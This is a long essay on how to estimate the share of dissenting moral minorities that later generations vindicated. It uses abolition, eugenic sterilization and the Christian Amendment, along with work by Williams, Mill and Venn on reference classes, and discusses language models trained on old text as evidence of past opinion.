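# Estimating how often dissenting moral minorities were later vindicated

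## The question and the terms it needs

A moral minority is a group that holds a moral view most of a population rejects or ignores. Some moral minorities held views that nearly everyone now accepts. Opponents of slavery are the standard example, and people with unpopular moral views often cite them when they ask for a hearing. At least in principle, one could calculate what share of all the moral demands that small groups have pressed against prevailing opinion were accepted by later generations. No agreed estimate exists, partly because minority causes have ended in very different ways and people remember some endings much better than others. Three American causes show the range of outcomes.

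### Slavery, sterilization and God in the Constitution

In February 1790 an abolitionist society in Pennsylvania petitioned the first US Congress to restore liberty to enslaved people and to discourage the slave trade as far as its powers allowed. The society's president, Benjamin Franklin, signed the petition. Empire and American Religion's *Congressional debate over an anti-slavery petition* (2026) reprints some of the House speeches that followed. Thomas Tucker of South Carolina called the petition "a mischievous attempt" and warned that the southern states would never submit to a general emancipation without a civil war. James Jackson of Georgia argued that the Bible supported slavery throughout and that every government in history had permitted it. A majority of the House still voted to send the slavery petitions to a committee, according to George Washington University's *Petitioning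 the Federal Government*. But Congress did not act to end slavery, and in 1800 it turned down another petition, from Absalom Jones and 70 other free Black men in and around Philadelphia, according to the National Park Service. As late as 1861, Congress passed a constitutional amendment to preserve slavery permanently, but the Civil War broke out before the states could consider it (Blackerby 2015, *Amending America*). The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and almost nobody now defends it.

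Compulsory sterilization took the opposite course. Its advocates belonged to the eugenics movement, which aimed to improve a population's heredity by controlling who had children. In 1905 the governor of Pennsylvania, Samuel Pennypacker, vetoed a sterilization bill because he said it would "inflict cruelty upon a helpless class in the community". Indiana passed the first eugenic law in 1907. The state's supreme court struck it down, but the legislature wrote a replacement that stayed in force until 1974, according to *The Limits of Morality* (Toner, 2019). A table in *Republicans, Democrats, Doctors* (2023), an article on the lawmakers behind these statutes, lists twelve states with sterilization laws by the end of 1913. It also reports that 2,424 people were sterilized in Indiana and 20,108 in California.

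Many supporters of the eugenics movement thought of themselves as progressives. Teaching American History's *Veto of Pennsylvania Eugenics Law* names Theodore Roosevelt, W. E. B. Du Bois and Margaret Sanger among them. But a sterilization referendum failed in Oregon in 1913, and Nebraska's governor vetoed a bill that year as "only an experiment", though the state had its law by 1915. Nobody polled the public, so we can only guess how small a minority the first advocates were. It is clearer that legislatures adopted the cause and that later opinion condemned it.

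The campaign to write God into the US Constitution is much less familiar. Apart from the phrase "Year of our Lord", the Constitution of 1787 does not mention a deity, and some Americans regarded the omission as a national sin. Among the earliest were the Covenanters, a small Presbyterian sect with Scottish roots. The political scientist John Vile cites an 1823 case in South Carolina in which some of them refused to serve on grand juries under such a government. In February 1863, during the Civil War, a Presbyterian layman named John Alexander brought a proposal to an interdenominational convention in Xenia, Ohio. He wanted the preamble to recognize "Jesus, the Messiah, the Saviour and Lord of all" and to name the law of God as "the paramount rule". The proposal became known as the Christian Amendment, and in 1864 its supporters founded what became the National Reform Association to promote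 it. They denied that they wanted an established church. *Proposed Constitutional Amendments on Religious Establishments*, by Gillman, Graber and Whittington, reprints a speech from the movement's 1874 proceedings in which the Reverend T. P. Stevenson argued that the nation should acknowledge God directly, without giving any denomination an advantage.

Some respected people were sympathetic to this minority. The Amendments Project's *The God Amendments*, a history based on a count of proposed amendments, describes a "noncommittal half-endorsement" from Abraham Lincoln and approval from senators including Charles Sumner, a leading opponent of slavery. The movement's own manual claims that Lincoln privately hoped to grant the request in his second term, but the movement had a strong interest in that being true. The House Judiciary Committee refused in 1874, reasoning that the country was meant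 as a home for the oppressed of all nations, "whether Christian or Pagan". Supporters came back in 1876 with more than 35,000 signatures. In 1894 the committee shelved the amendment again, with one dissenting vote, and *The National Reform Association*, an article in an Oregon newspaper, said the backers had "more zeal than common sense". Two years later a *Los Angeles Times* reporter mentioned them in a passage about the "cranks" who came to Washington to have their ideas made law.

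Then the movement faded. Members of Congress kept proposing to recognize God in the Constitution, 236 times since 1894 by the Amendments Project's count, but 121 of those proposals date from 1963 to 1965, after the Supreme Court ruled against school-sponsored prayer and Bible reading. Most of these concerned school prayer, and almost none mentioned Christ. The last of the 236 came in 2005, and none succeeded.

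Nobody seems to have counted how often people invoke each of these causes, but reformers often compare themselves with the abolitionists and almost never with the National Reform Association. The contrast is sharper for the Covenanters, who pressed both demands. They were among the country's earliest abolitionists, yet the publisher's description in Law and Religion Forum's *Moore, “Founding Sins”* (2015) calls them "now mostly forgotten", and the historian Timothy Wesley (2016), in his review of *Founding Sins*, credits Moore with rescuing them from "near anonymity".

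The amendment's supporters compared their cause to abolition. Alexander's 1863 paper treated slavery as an outgrowth of a deeper sin, the neglect of God, and so presented his amendment as the more important reform. McAllister (1927), in *Christian Civil Government in America*, a manual the association was still reissuing twenty years after his death, argued that the nation had been forced to choose between slavery and freedom and would likewise have to choose between secularism and Christianity. He was sure the cause would win. Anyone with an unpopular moral view can draw the same parallel, so it does not distinguish the causes that succeed from those that fail. Finding out what does distinguish them would require knowing how the other causes turned out.

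### What the terms mean

A *cause* is one moral demand that people can accept or refuse by itself. Franklin's petitioners had at least two, ending the slave trade and ending slavery. Congress banned the import of slaves in 1808, the first year the Constitution allowed it, but slavery lasted until 1865, and the slave trade inside the country grew. Anyone who treats "antislavery" as a single cause has to pick one of those dates or blur them.

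Whether a view belongs to a *moral minority* depends on the population and the time, so both need stating. By 1790, antislavery opinion had prevailed in Pennsylvania, which had already passed an abolition law. In Georgia the same opinion could hardly be voiced, and by Jackson's account a federal judge who tried to free slaves there might have been in danger of his life.

A cause is *vindicated* when it later turns out to be right, which can mean three different things. Adoption means that the demand became law or common practice. Endorsement means that most people in some later population think the cause was right. Correctness means that the cause was morally right, whatever later people did or thought. The abolition of slavery has been adopted and endorsed, and hardly anyone would dispute that it was correct. Compulsory sterilization was adopted and later abandoned, and is now a *repudiated*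 cause, one that later opinion judges wrong. The Christian Amendment was never adopted, and most people today have no opinion of it because they have never heard of it.

A *vindication rate* is the share of minority causes in a defined set that achieved vindication in a stated sense. Of the three American causes, two succeeded by adoption and one by present endorsement. If the Christian Amendment is left out because nobody remembers it, the rates rise to two out of two and one out of two. Three hand-picked cases cannot be used to estimate a general rate, but longer lists drawn from memory also overstate it because they omit forgotten failures (survivorship bias).

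A vindication rate is one kind of *base rate*, which is how often an outcome occurs in a class of similar cases, before considering the details of any particular case. Ryan Beck's essay for forecasters, *When Should You Deviate From the Base Rate?*, gives the example of a population in which 5% of people have red hair. If you pick one person at random, the chance of picking a redhead is 5%. Beck contrasts this with a country that has tested a long-range missile in 5% of the past fifty years. Five percent may be a sensible starting point for next year, but missile tests don't happen at random and depend mostly on politics. Moral causes are much more like missile tests than random draws from a population.

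The set of past cases with which someone compares a new one is the *reference class*, and the choice of class can determine the estimate. Beck's example is US inflation, as seen early in the COVID-19 pandemic. Annual inflation had exceeded 5% in 15 of the previous 73 years, about 20%, but in none of the previous 30. Beck quotes the logician John Venn, who observed in 1876 that any single thing has countless properties and so belongs to countless classes. Venn preferred narrow classes because they resemble the case more closely, but he conceded that a class that is too narrow has too few cases to estimate a rate from. For the Christian Amendment, the class might be proposed constitutional amendments, religious reform movements, or causes that at least one prominent senator supported, and there is no reason to expect the same rate from each.

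A *sampling frame* is the list from which someone draws cases, ideally compiled before anybody knew the outcomes. McAllister's manual describes something close to this. In the last years of the nineteenth century, the Associated Press of Reforms circulated a sheet of ninety questions about proposed reforms, to be answered "Yes", "No" or "Doubtful". The compilers could not know which reforms would succeed, so a complete copy would be a useful frame, at least for the causes that Christian reformers of the time cared about. The manual reprints only seven of the questions, including ones on Sunday rest for barbers and news-dealers, a ban on shop pictures that might arouse lust in the young, and a preamble acknowledging God. Those seven would make a poor frame because McAllister picked them to show how prominent his association's ideas were.

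A *prior* is the probability someone gives to a claim before weighing the arguments and evidence for it. A person who knows only that a moral view is unpopular might use a vindication rate as their prior, then raise or lower that probability as they hear the arguments.

### Who wants the number, and what it depends on

Reformers have an interest in a high rate. If most despised moral minorities turned out to be right, being despised would be evidence in the reformers' favor, or at least not evidence against them. Their opponents can cite eugenics as a counterexample. Both sides are appealing to a frequency that neither has measured. Also, a majority's error about one question does not by itself make any particular critic right.

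A larger group, including editors, teachers, voters and charity donors, has no cause of its own to promote but must decide how much time an unpopular moral view deserves. They cannot examine every such view in depth. Ignoring these views would be reckless if one in three turned out to be right, but a quick look at most of them might be enough if only one in a thousand did. Developers of AI systems face a similar decision when they choose how a system should answer contested moral questions, and whether it should ever favor a view that most people reject.

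Blackerby reports that members of Congress have proposed more than 11,000 constitutional amendments and that the states have ratified 27, fewer than one in 400. The figure is real and the list is unusually complete, but treating it as a vindication rate for moral minorities requires several choices, each of which changes the result.

The number of failures depends on the unit counted. The 236 proposals about God are 236 failures if one counts proposals, and perhaps two or three if one counts causes. It also depends on who counts as a minority. Some amendments had broad public support and still failed, because an amendment needs two-thirds of both houses of Congress and three-quarters of the states. Many proposed amendments were not moral demands, such as an 1846 resolution to choose the president by drawing a ball from a bowl.

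The definition of vindication matters just as much. Two proposals to bar duelists from federal office failed, but dueling died out anyway. The Child Labor Amendment of 1924 never took effect, but later statutes achieved much of what its supporters wanted. These efforts count as defeats if vindication requires the proposal itself to be adopted.

The question also needs a *horizon*, the time allowed between a cause's appearance and the judgment of its outcome. The Eighteenth Amendment, which established Prohibition, would have counted as a success in 1920 but as a failure after its repeal in 1933. The effort to end slavery across the United States would have counted as a failure in 1800, and eugenic sterilization would have counted as a success in 1930.

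The hardest choice is how to treat causes that never got onto any list. An amendment enters the count only if a member of Congress introduces it, and no member formally introduced the Christian Amendment for decades after the convention at Xenia. A researcher working only from a list of introduced amendments would miss the campaign's first thirty years, including the petition with 35,000 signatures. The campaign had a newspaper, a national association and access to a president. Most minority causes have had none of these, and most of the causes that people can now name come from a few countries whose archives English-speaking scholars know well.

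## Why a mistaken majority does not make its critics right

People who compare an unpopular cause with abolition are relying on an argument that they rarely state in full. Written out, it goes roughly like this:

1. Past majorities were gravely wrong about moral questions.
2. Minorities recognized those errors first.
3. Today's majorities are probably making grave moral errors too.
4. So the views of today's moral minorities deserve high credence, meaning that we should think each of them fairly likely to be true.

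The first three statements are each defensible, with some qualifications. The fourth doesn't follow from them, because none of them is about how many of the majority's critics were also wrong.

### How wrong majorities have been

John Stuart Mill wrote in *On Liberty* (1859) that every age had held many opinions that later ages found false and even absurd, and he expected later ages to reject many opinions of his own time too. One of his examples is the Roman emperor Marcus Aurelius, whom he thought the gentlest of rulers and perhaps the most enlightened man of his day. Marcus Aurelius authorized the persecution of Christians because he sincerely believed that Christianity would dissolve society.

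In *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, the philosopher Evan Williams (2015) argues that his own society is probably committing a moral catastrophe without recognizing it. By this he means serious, large-scale wrongdoing for which many people share responsibility. He argues that almost every society we know of practiced systematic discrimination, fought unnecessary wars or tortured people as a matter of course, and that many of those responsible seem to have thought they were doing right. The Romans considered themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Americans took racial segregation for granted when Williams's parents were growing up, and he doubts that his own generation happens to be the first to get everything right.

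Williams says that he is not a historian and that the historical part is largely his own impression. He also assumes that there are moral facts an entire society can miss. Someone who thinks morality is just what a society accepts would reject that assumption.

Even if we grant all this, the induction supports only the claim that nearly every society had at least one terrible blind spot. Most of each society's moral views could still have been sound. Roman majorities presumably disapproved of murdering neighbors and cheating friends, and later majorities agreed. The *overturn rate*, the share of majority moral views in a defined set that were later given up, could therefore be low even in a society guilty of something monstrous.

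Williams's second argument shows how this can happen, though he uses it for a different purpose. He considers fifteen independent claims, such as that legal abortion is not a moral catastrophe and that the high US incarceration rate is not one. Someone who is 95% confident in each should be only about 46% confident in all fifteen (0.95 to the power of 15). That leaves a 54% chance that at least one is false, and Williams thinks these figures are conservative. But each claim still has a 95% chance of being true, so someone campaigning against one of these practices has only a 5% chance of being right. Even if we learned that at least one of the fifteen claims was false, the probability that a particular one was false would rise only to about 9%.

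### Whether minorities saw it first

The second statement is close to true by definition. If most people now reject a view that most people once accepted, somebody must have rejected it when few others did. We should therefore expect to find an early minority behind almost every moral reform, even if early minorities rarely succeed, so we can't infer from the abolitionists' example what fraction of minorities start reforms.

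Williams thinks a society could also be catastrophically wrong about a question that nobody has raised. His deliberately strange example, drawn from neuroscience, is that each human brain might contain a second consciousness in one hemisphere that takes orders from the dominant one in the other. If so, there would be 300 million slaves in America whom nobody has tried to help. This is very unlikely, but in a case like this the majority and nearly all of its critics would be wrong.

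More often, critics exist but contradict one another. Williams describes several ways in which current practice could be catastrophic, depending on who has moral standing. If all human organisms have a right to life, the United States has tolerated the equivalent of about a million murders a year. If even slight consciousness matters, the slaughter of a hundred million pigs a year is a catastrophe. If neither fetuses nor animals matter morally, the culture is wrongly pressing about a million women a year to raise children after accidental pregnancies. The last view contradicts each of the other two, yet people who hold any of them can point to the same record of mistaken majorities. So can people who think courts punish criminals too harshly and people who think courts are too lenient.

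### Wrong 60% of the time, right 6% of the time

A simple example shows how far apart the two rates can be. Suppose the majority view on moral questions is wrong 60% of the time, and every question has ten rival dissenting views, exactly one of which is right whenever the majority is wrong. Suppose also that later generations give up exactly the majority views that were wrong, so the overturn rate is 60%.

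Suppose the majority is wrong on 60 of 100 questions, and 60 of the 1,000 dissenting views are right. The vindication rate, in the sense of correctness, is then 6%. The majority is usually mistaken, but its view is right 40% of the time, more than six times as often as the average dissenting view.

In general, if the majority is wrong with frequency *w* and there are *n* rival views of which exactly one is then right, the average dissenting view is right with frequency *w*/*n*. The results change a good deal with the assumptions:

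| Majority view wrong | Rival dissenting views | A dissenter is right when the majority is wrong | Majority view right | Average dissenting view right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1 | always | 40% | 60% |
| 60% | 2 | always | 40% | 30% |
| 60% | 10 | always | 40% | 6% |
| 60% | 10 | half the time | 40% | 3% |
| 91% | 10 | always | 9% | 9% |

In the last row, the average dissenter is as likely to be right as the majority. With *n* rivals, this happens when the majority is wrong *n*/(*n* + 1) of the time, which is half the time for one rival and ten times out of eleven for ten.

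When a moral question has only two answers, a mistaken majority does make its opponents right. Slavery, for example, is either permissible or it isn't. For such questions, the first row of the table applies and the overturn rate equals the vindication rate. But causes usually demand something more specific than the denial of what most people think. American opponents of slavery disagreed about whether emancipation should be immediate or gradual, and about whether freed people should stay in the country. The vindication rate therefore depends on how many rival views we count, which depends on how finely we divide them.

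The 6% is also only an average across the ten dissenting views, which need not be equally plausible. Someone who has studied the question might reasonably think that one of them is probably right. That confidence would have to come from the arguments for that view, because the majority's bad record supports all ten equally.

### Rejected views and ignored ones

Participants in the Effective Altruism Forum argued over these rates at the end of December 2021. The forum serves a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited resources. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) had criticized the study of existential risk (threats such as human extinction) and called for more democratic ways of deciding which risks to take. Carla Zoe Cremer presented the paper on the forum in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics*, a post that drew more than 300 comments.

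One commenter read the paper as distrusting any view that most of the world's people do not hold. The commenter objected that world opinion had been a very poor guide to morality, citing the appalling way most people regarded women, animals and members of other races a few centuries ago. The commenter asked whether Jeremy Bentham, Mill, or Benjamin Lay, an eighteenth-century Quaker who denounced slavery, should have kept quiet. Another participant answered that when a small, unrepresentative group disagrees with most of humanity, it should look at how similar groups went wrong. The first commenter thought being in a minority was a very weak sign of error. Because there are so many ways to define the minority, the commenter also thought it was "not at all clear" whether minority or majority views had the worse base rate.

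In the next reply, a participant argued that there is a "crazy number" of minority views, down to delusions that only one person holds, and that most of them must be wrong. We hear more about the ones that turned out to be correct. The participant therefore found it very implausible that minority views are correct more often than majority views. The objector conceded that this was a fair point, but still regarded disagreement with most experts as a much greater warning sign than disagreement with most people. The participant who had urged caution also gave some ground, agreeing that all groups make errors and that the useful exercise is to study how similar small groups have failed.

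Nobody in the exchange had any data. I think the counting argument is right, since a question has at most one majority view and can have any number of minority ones. But private delusions lower the average for minority views, and we learn little about organized causes from that. Hardly anyone deciding whether to listen to a movement is choosing at random among every odd belief in the population. *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, a post by the LessWrong user taw, raises the same problem about scientific disputes, where contrarians usually lose but the odds depend on which disputes one groups together.

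The participant who made the counting argument also distinguished between dissenting from a strongly held majority view and holding a view about something the majority mostly ignores. This distinction matters to the argument from abolition. When James Jackson defended slavery in Congress in 1790, he had reasons for his position, and the petitioners had to show that he was wrong. Williams's suggestion about a second consciousness contradicts no settled opinion, because most people have never thought about it.

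When most people have considered a view and rejected it, their rejection is some evidence against it, although much weaker evidence if they profit from the practice in question, as slaveholders did. A dissenter on a neglected question has less to overcome, because the silence of people who have never considered a view is hardly evidence against it. But nobody has tested the view either, and the number of possible claims about neglected questions is enormous. The overturn rate does not apply to these questions, since there is no majority view to give up. Past majorities actually held their mistaken views about slavery and religious persecution, so their errors are poor evidence about how often an idea that most people ignore turns out to be right.

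### Minorities that were right and lost

Reformers might also defend a higher rate by arguing that many minorities were right and lost anyway. They could cite Mill, who called it a "pleasant falsehood" that truth always triumphs over persecution. By his count, the Reformation broke out at least twenty times before Luther, and the authorities suppressed it each time. His examples included Arnold of Brescia, Savonarola, the Lollards and the Hussites. Even after Luther, persecution rooted out Protestantism in Spain, Italy, Flanders and the Austrian empire, and Mill thought it would most likely have done the same in England if Queen Mary had lived or Queen Elizabeth had died.

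Milder pressure also hides opinions. In Mill's England, social intolerance killed nobody, but it led people to disguise unpopular views or make no effort to spread them. Mill thought truth's one real advantage was that people tend to rediscover it, until it reappears at a time when it can escape persecution and grow too strong to suppress.

If Mill is right, a count based on adoption or endorsement will miss some correct causes. It will also miss wrong ones, because Mill thought that people are often as zealous for error as for truth and that enough punishment will generally stop either from spreading. Suppose a historian can trace 1,000 dissenting views, 60 of them right, and that persecution erased another 500 from the record. The true rate is above 6% only if more than 30 of the erased views were right, which the historian cannot check. Mill's own list of suppressed truths is also open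 to dispute. He could include the movements before Luther partly because he was writing for a largely Protestant country, and a Catholic reader might have called several of them errors.

### What a likely error gives a critic

Williams says he does not identify the catastrophe he thinks is probably happening. He also asks readers who are already activists to imagine a society organized exactly as they think best. Even then, he argues, a catastrophe would probably be happening, because there are so many ways to go wrong. The argument therefore applies to the dissenter's ideal society as much as to the present one.

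Belief in a particular moral catastrophe tends to rest on claims about that case, as a Substack post about Williams's paper by the blogger Bentham's Bulldog shows. The blogger praises the paper but believes that a catastrophe is possible mainly because of a conviction that one is happening now, in the facilities that produce nearly all of our meat. That conviction depends on claims about animals and how farms treat them, and someone who doubted those claims would not find them more convincing after reading about the Romans' moral errors. Knowing that we are probably making some moral mistake is much less useful than identifying it. Gwern Branwen's *The Narrowing Circle* raises a related question about moral progress, asking why, if we knew in advance what progress people would make, we haven't made it already.

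Critics can also make things worse. *disciplined iconoclasm*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, accepts that society is often wrong and asks whether a dissenter can improve on society's own methods of correcting errors without adding more error. The early advocates of compulsory sterilization thought they were correcting a serious error, and tens of thousands of people lost the ability to have children as a result.

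Mill's argument for letting dissenters speak holds even if few of them are later vindicated. He thought that silencing even one person who disagreed with everyone else would be unjustified, because people who suppress a correct opinion lose the chance to correct their own mistake, and people who suppress a wrong one lose the clearer understanding that comes from arguing against it.

Williams's advice is similarly general. He wants societies to put resources into moral and scientific inquiry, even if that takes sacrifices like those they accept in wartime, and to keep their institutions easy to change. He criticizes Congress for passing the 1861 amendment that would have protected slavery permanently, because even slavery's defenders should have allowed that they might be wrong. He makes the same complaint about the Eighteenth Amendment, whose supporters wrote a ban on alcohol into the Constitution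 when they could have given Congress the power to regulate it. When opinion turned against Prohibition, an ordinary majority could not undo it.

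## What to count, and who counts as a minority

The 6% vindication rate for dissenting views came from an invented example. To estimate a real rate, a historian would need a list of past dissent and would have to decide whether to count people, organizations, movements, causes, or written demands such as petitions. This choice can change the rate several-fold, even when everyone agrees on the facts.

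### One winner with 60 societies

Suppose ten moral causes appear in one country in the same decade, and the country later adopts only one of them. The adopted cause has 60 societies campaigning for it, and each of the other nine has 5. The vindication rate is 10% if we count causes but 57% if we count societies, because 60 of the 105 societies campaigned for the adopted cause.

The example extends to the other units. Suppose the winning societies had 200 members each and the losing ones 40. Suppose also that the winners sent 20 petitions before they succeeded, while the supporters of each failed cause sent 30 over decades of trying, and that the ten causes came from four movements, only one of which won anything.

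| Unit | On the winning side | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petition | 20 | 290 | 7% |
| Cause | 1 | 10 | 10% |
| Movement | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Society | 60 | 105 | 57% |
| Member | 12,000 | 13,800 | 87% |

Counting societies or members favors the winners, partly because people join causes that seem to be winning. If the historian had counted societies when each cause had only one, the rate by society would also have been 10%. Counting petitions can favor the losers, because people who get what they want stop asking, while the losers may go on asking, as the sponsors of the 236 constitutional proposals about God did.

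Each of these rates is the correct answer to some question. A newspaper editor who opens a letter from a randomly chosen society has a 57% chance of hearing from the winning side, while an editor who picks one of the ten causes at random has a 10% chance of picking the winner. Someone who wants a prior for a new moral demand is in the second editor's position, so the cause is the natural unit to count.

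The 60 societies also won together, so they count as one success. Treating them as 60 separate successes makes the evidence look much stronger than it is. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 47% to 67% for 60 successes in 105 independent trials, but from below 1% to about 45% for one success in ten. Researchers do count organizations, though the sociologist William Gamson drew criticism for doing so in his study of American protest.

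People and movements are also awkward units because they make several demands at once. The Covenanters opposed slavery and wanted the Constitution to acknowledge Christ, so a single entry for them would have to count as both a success and a failure.

Counting causes is difficult because someone has to decide where one ends and the next begins. Suppose one cause in ten succeeded. If the historian splits that cause into three demands, all of which the country adopted, the rate rises from 1 in 10 to 3 in 12. A workable rule is to separate two demands if people at the time accepted one and refused the other. Ending the slave trade and ending slavery are two causes under this rule. The rule doesn't depend on how things turned out, but historians know far more about the disagreements inside successful movements than inside forgotten ones. They will therefore tend to split successful causes more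 finely than failed ones, which raises the rate.

### Which past causes to compare with

Anyone with a list of past causes still has to choose a reference class for the new one. Venn preferred narrow classes, but he saw that this preference gives no answer when two classes overlap and neither contains the other. He imagined that living in Madeira harmed nine out of ten English people and helped nine out of ten people with consumption (tuberculosis). These figures don't settle whether John Smith, a consumptive Englishman, should go, because they would fit whether nearly all consumptive Englishmen died there or nearly all recovered. Venn thought a sensible person would rely on the figure for consumptives and ignore the one for the English, but he admitted that this judgment comes from outside the statistics.

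Like John Smith, the present campaign against factory farming belongs to two classes that may have different success rates. It asks people to extend moral concern to a group they exploit, as abolition did, and to give up something they enjoy, as Prohibition did. Nobody has measured the success rate of either class, but suppose that 30 of 50 past causes succeeded in the class with abolition and 5 of 50 in the class with Prohibition. Suppose also that five of those causes, like the campaign, belong to both classes. All five might have succeeded, or none of them, without changing either total. The historian would have to look up the outcomes of those five causes, and would have a sample of only five.

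Venn also noticed that people choose the class that suits them. An insurance office could sell cover at either the English rate or the consumptive rate and break even, until consumptive Englishmen learned which was cheaper and all applied as consumptives. Reformers do much the same when they present themselves as heirs of the abolitionists, as do opponents who compare them with the eugenicists.

Philosophers used to treat the reference class problem mainly as a difficulty for frequentism, the view that probabilities are frequencies. Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that it also troubles versions of the other main accounts, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief. He proposed treating every probability as relative to a condition. A cause's chance of success given that it extends moral concern can then differ from its chance given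 that it asks for a sacrifice, and both can be correct. Hájek conceded that someone who knows both descriptions fit must still decide which probability to act on.

When taw raised the problem in *Contrarianism and reference class forecasting*, one commenter used the term "reference class tennis" for disputes in which each side keeps proposing its own class, and recommended examining the case itself. Another answered that people examine cases so badly that even a crude comparison class does better. Neither offered data. For moral causes, examining the case means weighing the arguments for it, and that requires setting a prior first.

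Taw accepted that the trouble disappears when people agree on the class in advance, as they can when forecasting the cost of public projects. Advocates and opponents of a moral cause could also agree on the classes before anybody counted the outcomes, but they would probably find it hard because each side already has a fair idea of which classes favor it.

It is easier to use several reasonable classes and report the range. If the range is 2% to 8%, the choice of class hardly matters to an editor deciding how much time to spend on an unpopular view. A range of 2% to 60% shows that past frequencies won't settle the question. But the true rate for causes that closely resemble the new one can lie outside the range. In the factory farming example, the two classes gave 60% and 10%, and the rate among the five closest cases could have been 0% or 100%.

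Insurers and hospitals make thousands of predictions, so when two forecasting methods often disagree, they can check which one did worse in those cases. Historians of morality mostly can't do this. One of taw's commenters wanted a similar check for intellectual disputes, using a list of past topics coded by their features and by who turned out to be right, to show which features predict being right. For moral causes, such a list would be short, and the outcomes can take a century.

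### A minority of whom?

Abolitionism is the most famous minority cause, but people who call it one usually leave out the enslaved. In 1860 census takers counted 703,708 people in South Carolina, and 402,406 of them were slaves. If 1% of the free inhabitants opposed slavery, abolition was a fringe opinion among them. But if 87% of the enslaved also thought slavery was wrong, its opponents were a majority of the state's population (including children, for simplicity).

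Nobody polled enslaved people about slavery, but some ran away or rebelled, and free Black people such as Absalom Jones petitioned Congress. These actions are strong evidence that people did not accept their own enslavement. They are weaker evidence of a general principle, since a person can want to escape slavery without believing that nobody should own slaves. Still, most enslaved South Carolinians are unlikely to have sided with their owners, and leaving them out of the count treats them as if they had no view.

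Counting enslaved people could take abolition in South Carolina off the list of minority causes. In the ten-cause example, dropping the only success lowers the rate from 1 in 10 to 0 in 9. Abolition would instead illustrate that the people a practice harms may recognize the wrong well before the people who profit from it. Someone could fairly reply that abolitionists were a minority among those with the power to end slavery, and that this is the kind of minority that has to ask for a hearing. But that reply defines the population by power, and a historian who adopts that definition should apply it to the failed causes as well.

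The right population to count depends on what the rate is for. Voter opinion is the most useful for predicting adoption, but in most of the United States before 1920 it leaves out women. Educated opinion can differ sharply from general opinion. Compulsory sterilization had prominent supporters among scientists, officials and reformers, so it may have been respectable in universities while only a minority of the country supported it.

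For some causes, such as those concerning animals or people not yet born, nobody can ask the individuals most affected. When the people most affected can speak, they may disagree with those trying to help them, as the many women who campaigned against votes for women did. Worldwide opinion is the broadest standard, and participants in the Effective Altruism Forum debate used it when they worried about views that most of humanity rejects. For most of history, though, worldwide opinion is guesswork. A view can also be the majority opinion in one country and a minority opinion in the world, so it could count as a minority view by one standard and not the other.

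In any population the historian picks, some people will have no opinion. Suppose 10% favor a demand, 15% oppose it and 75% have never thought about it. Supporters and opponents are both minorities, and the majority hasn't rejected anything. Silence is much weaker evidence against a view than rejection, so a historian should record support and opposition separately. Opposition is easier to find than indifference because it leaves speeches, vetoes and hostile editorials. Indifference leaves no records, so it looks the same as opinion whose records were thrown away.

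### Measuring opinion before polls

Gallup's surveys began in 1935 and the General Social Survey, a long-running US study, in 1972. For earlier periods, historians have to use indirect evidence. Rough evidence is enough to show that a small sect or a few hundred petitioners were in the minority, because their supporters only need to be fewer than half the population. Such evidence is much weaker when support was near half.

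Referendums come closest to polls. Oregon's 1913 referendum, in which voters rejected a sterilization law, measures fairly directly what those who voted thought of the law. Votes in a legislature are less direct, because members trade favors, follow their parties and represent districts of unequal size. The wording of the motion matters too. The House vote of 1790 on the antislavery petitions showed only that most members were willing to have a committee consider them, not that they supported abolition.

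Petitions record people who couldn't vote, including women and free Black Americans. They give a minimum number of supporters and almost no information about opponents. The Christian Amendment's 35,000 signatures in 1876 came from a country of about 45 million people, or fewer than one in a thousand. Many sympathizers probably never saw the petition, so the true share was higher, but it would have had to be hundreds of times higher to reach a majority. Signatures also depend on how well the organizers did their work, and some people sign to please a neighbor. (Petition records can also serve as a list of causes, which is a separate use.)

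Newspapers show what editors thought, or what they believed their readers would tolerate. A sneer at "cranks", like the *Los Angeles Times* reporter's at the amendment's backers, is decent evidence that a view was unpopular with the people who ran the paper, but poor evidence of how many readers privately held it. A lack of coverage is even harder to interpret, since editors ignore both causes that nobody supports and causes they want to go away.

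Sermons have similar limits. They record the preacher's opinion, and usually only those that somebody thought worth printing have survived. But preachers who depended on their congregations for a living couldn't disagree with them too much for long, so a position preached in many ordinary churches was probably at least tolerable to the members. Church splits are better evidence because members had to take sides. American Methodists and Baptists divided over slavery in the 1840s, and the membership of the separate churches gives some idea of how opinion varied by region, though many people just followed their local church.

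Each of these four sources has different errors, so agreement among them is stronger evidence than a large amount of data from any one. If a cause lost a referendum, gathered few signatures and was mocked in newspapers of both parties, we can safely call its supporters a minority of voters. All four sources are least reliable for people who could not vote, write or choose their church.

### Asking a model trained on old text

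A new possibility is to question a language model trained only on text written up to a chosen date. Historians have tried this because modern chatbots know what happened later. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that modern models with extra training on period text could fool an automated judge of style, but that human readers could still tell their output from authentic writing. Several groups have therefore trained models from scratch on old text. In *History LLMs*, Göttlich, Loibner and Voth describe one such family, Ranke-4B, and hope that models of this kind will extend measures of attitudes and beliefs into the past. They say that their models reproduce the beliefs of a period more reliably than prompting does, but they do not compare the results with votes or other independent evidence of opinion.

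The closest thing to such a comparison is a side check in a psychology experiment. *Time Machine Experiments* (Yakura, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues, 2026) tested whether talking to a language model trained on old text changes how people today see the past. The model, Talkie, learned from 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) of English published before 1930. Talkie completed sentences about twelve moral questions, such as whether a married woman should take a paying job if her husband can support her. Eight of the questions came from early Gallup polls, and Talkie's usual answer was on the same side as the oldest available poll result for five of them.

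That is weak evidence, because someone tossing a coin for each question would match at least five of the eight polls 36% of the time. The comparison is also a little unfair to the model, because the polls date from 1936 or later, after its cut-off, and opinion may have changed by then. Yakura and colleagues treat the agreement as evidence about the model's voice, not as a test of whether it matches the opinion of its era.

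Tests of whether such models sound right have also had mixed results. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) contains 866 questions, based on 187 texts from 1831 to 1930, that models must answer as a writer of a particular time and place would. When models had to compose a passage, a recent commercial model scored best, at about 72 on a scale where authentic passages average 90. Talkie did much worse at writing, but it beat the other openly available models when the test measured the probability each model assigned to the authentic answers. The commercial models tended to caricature the past, for instance by making female characters too pious. A historian who relied on such caricatures would probably underestimate how much dissent there was.

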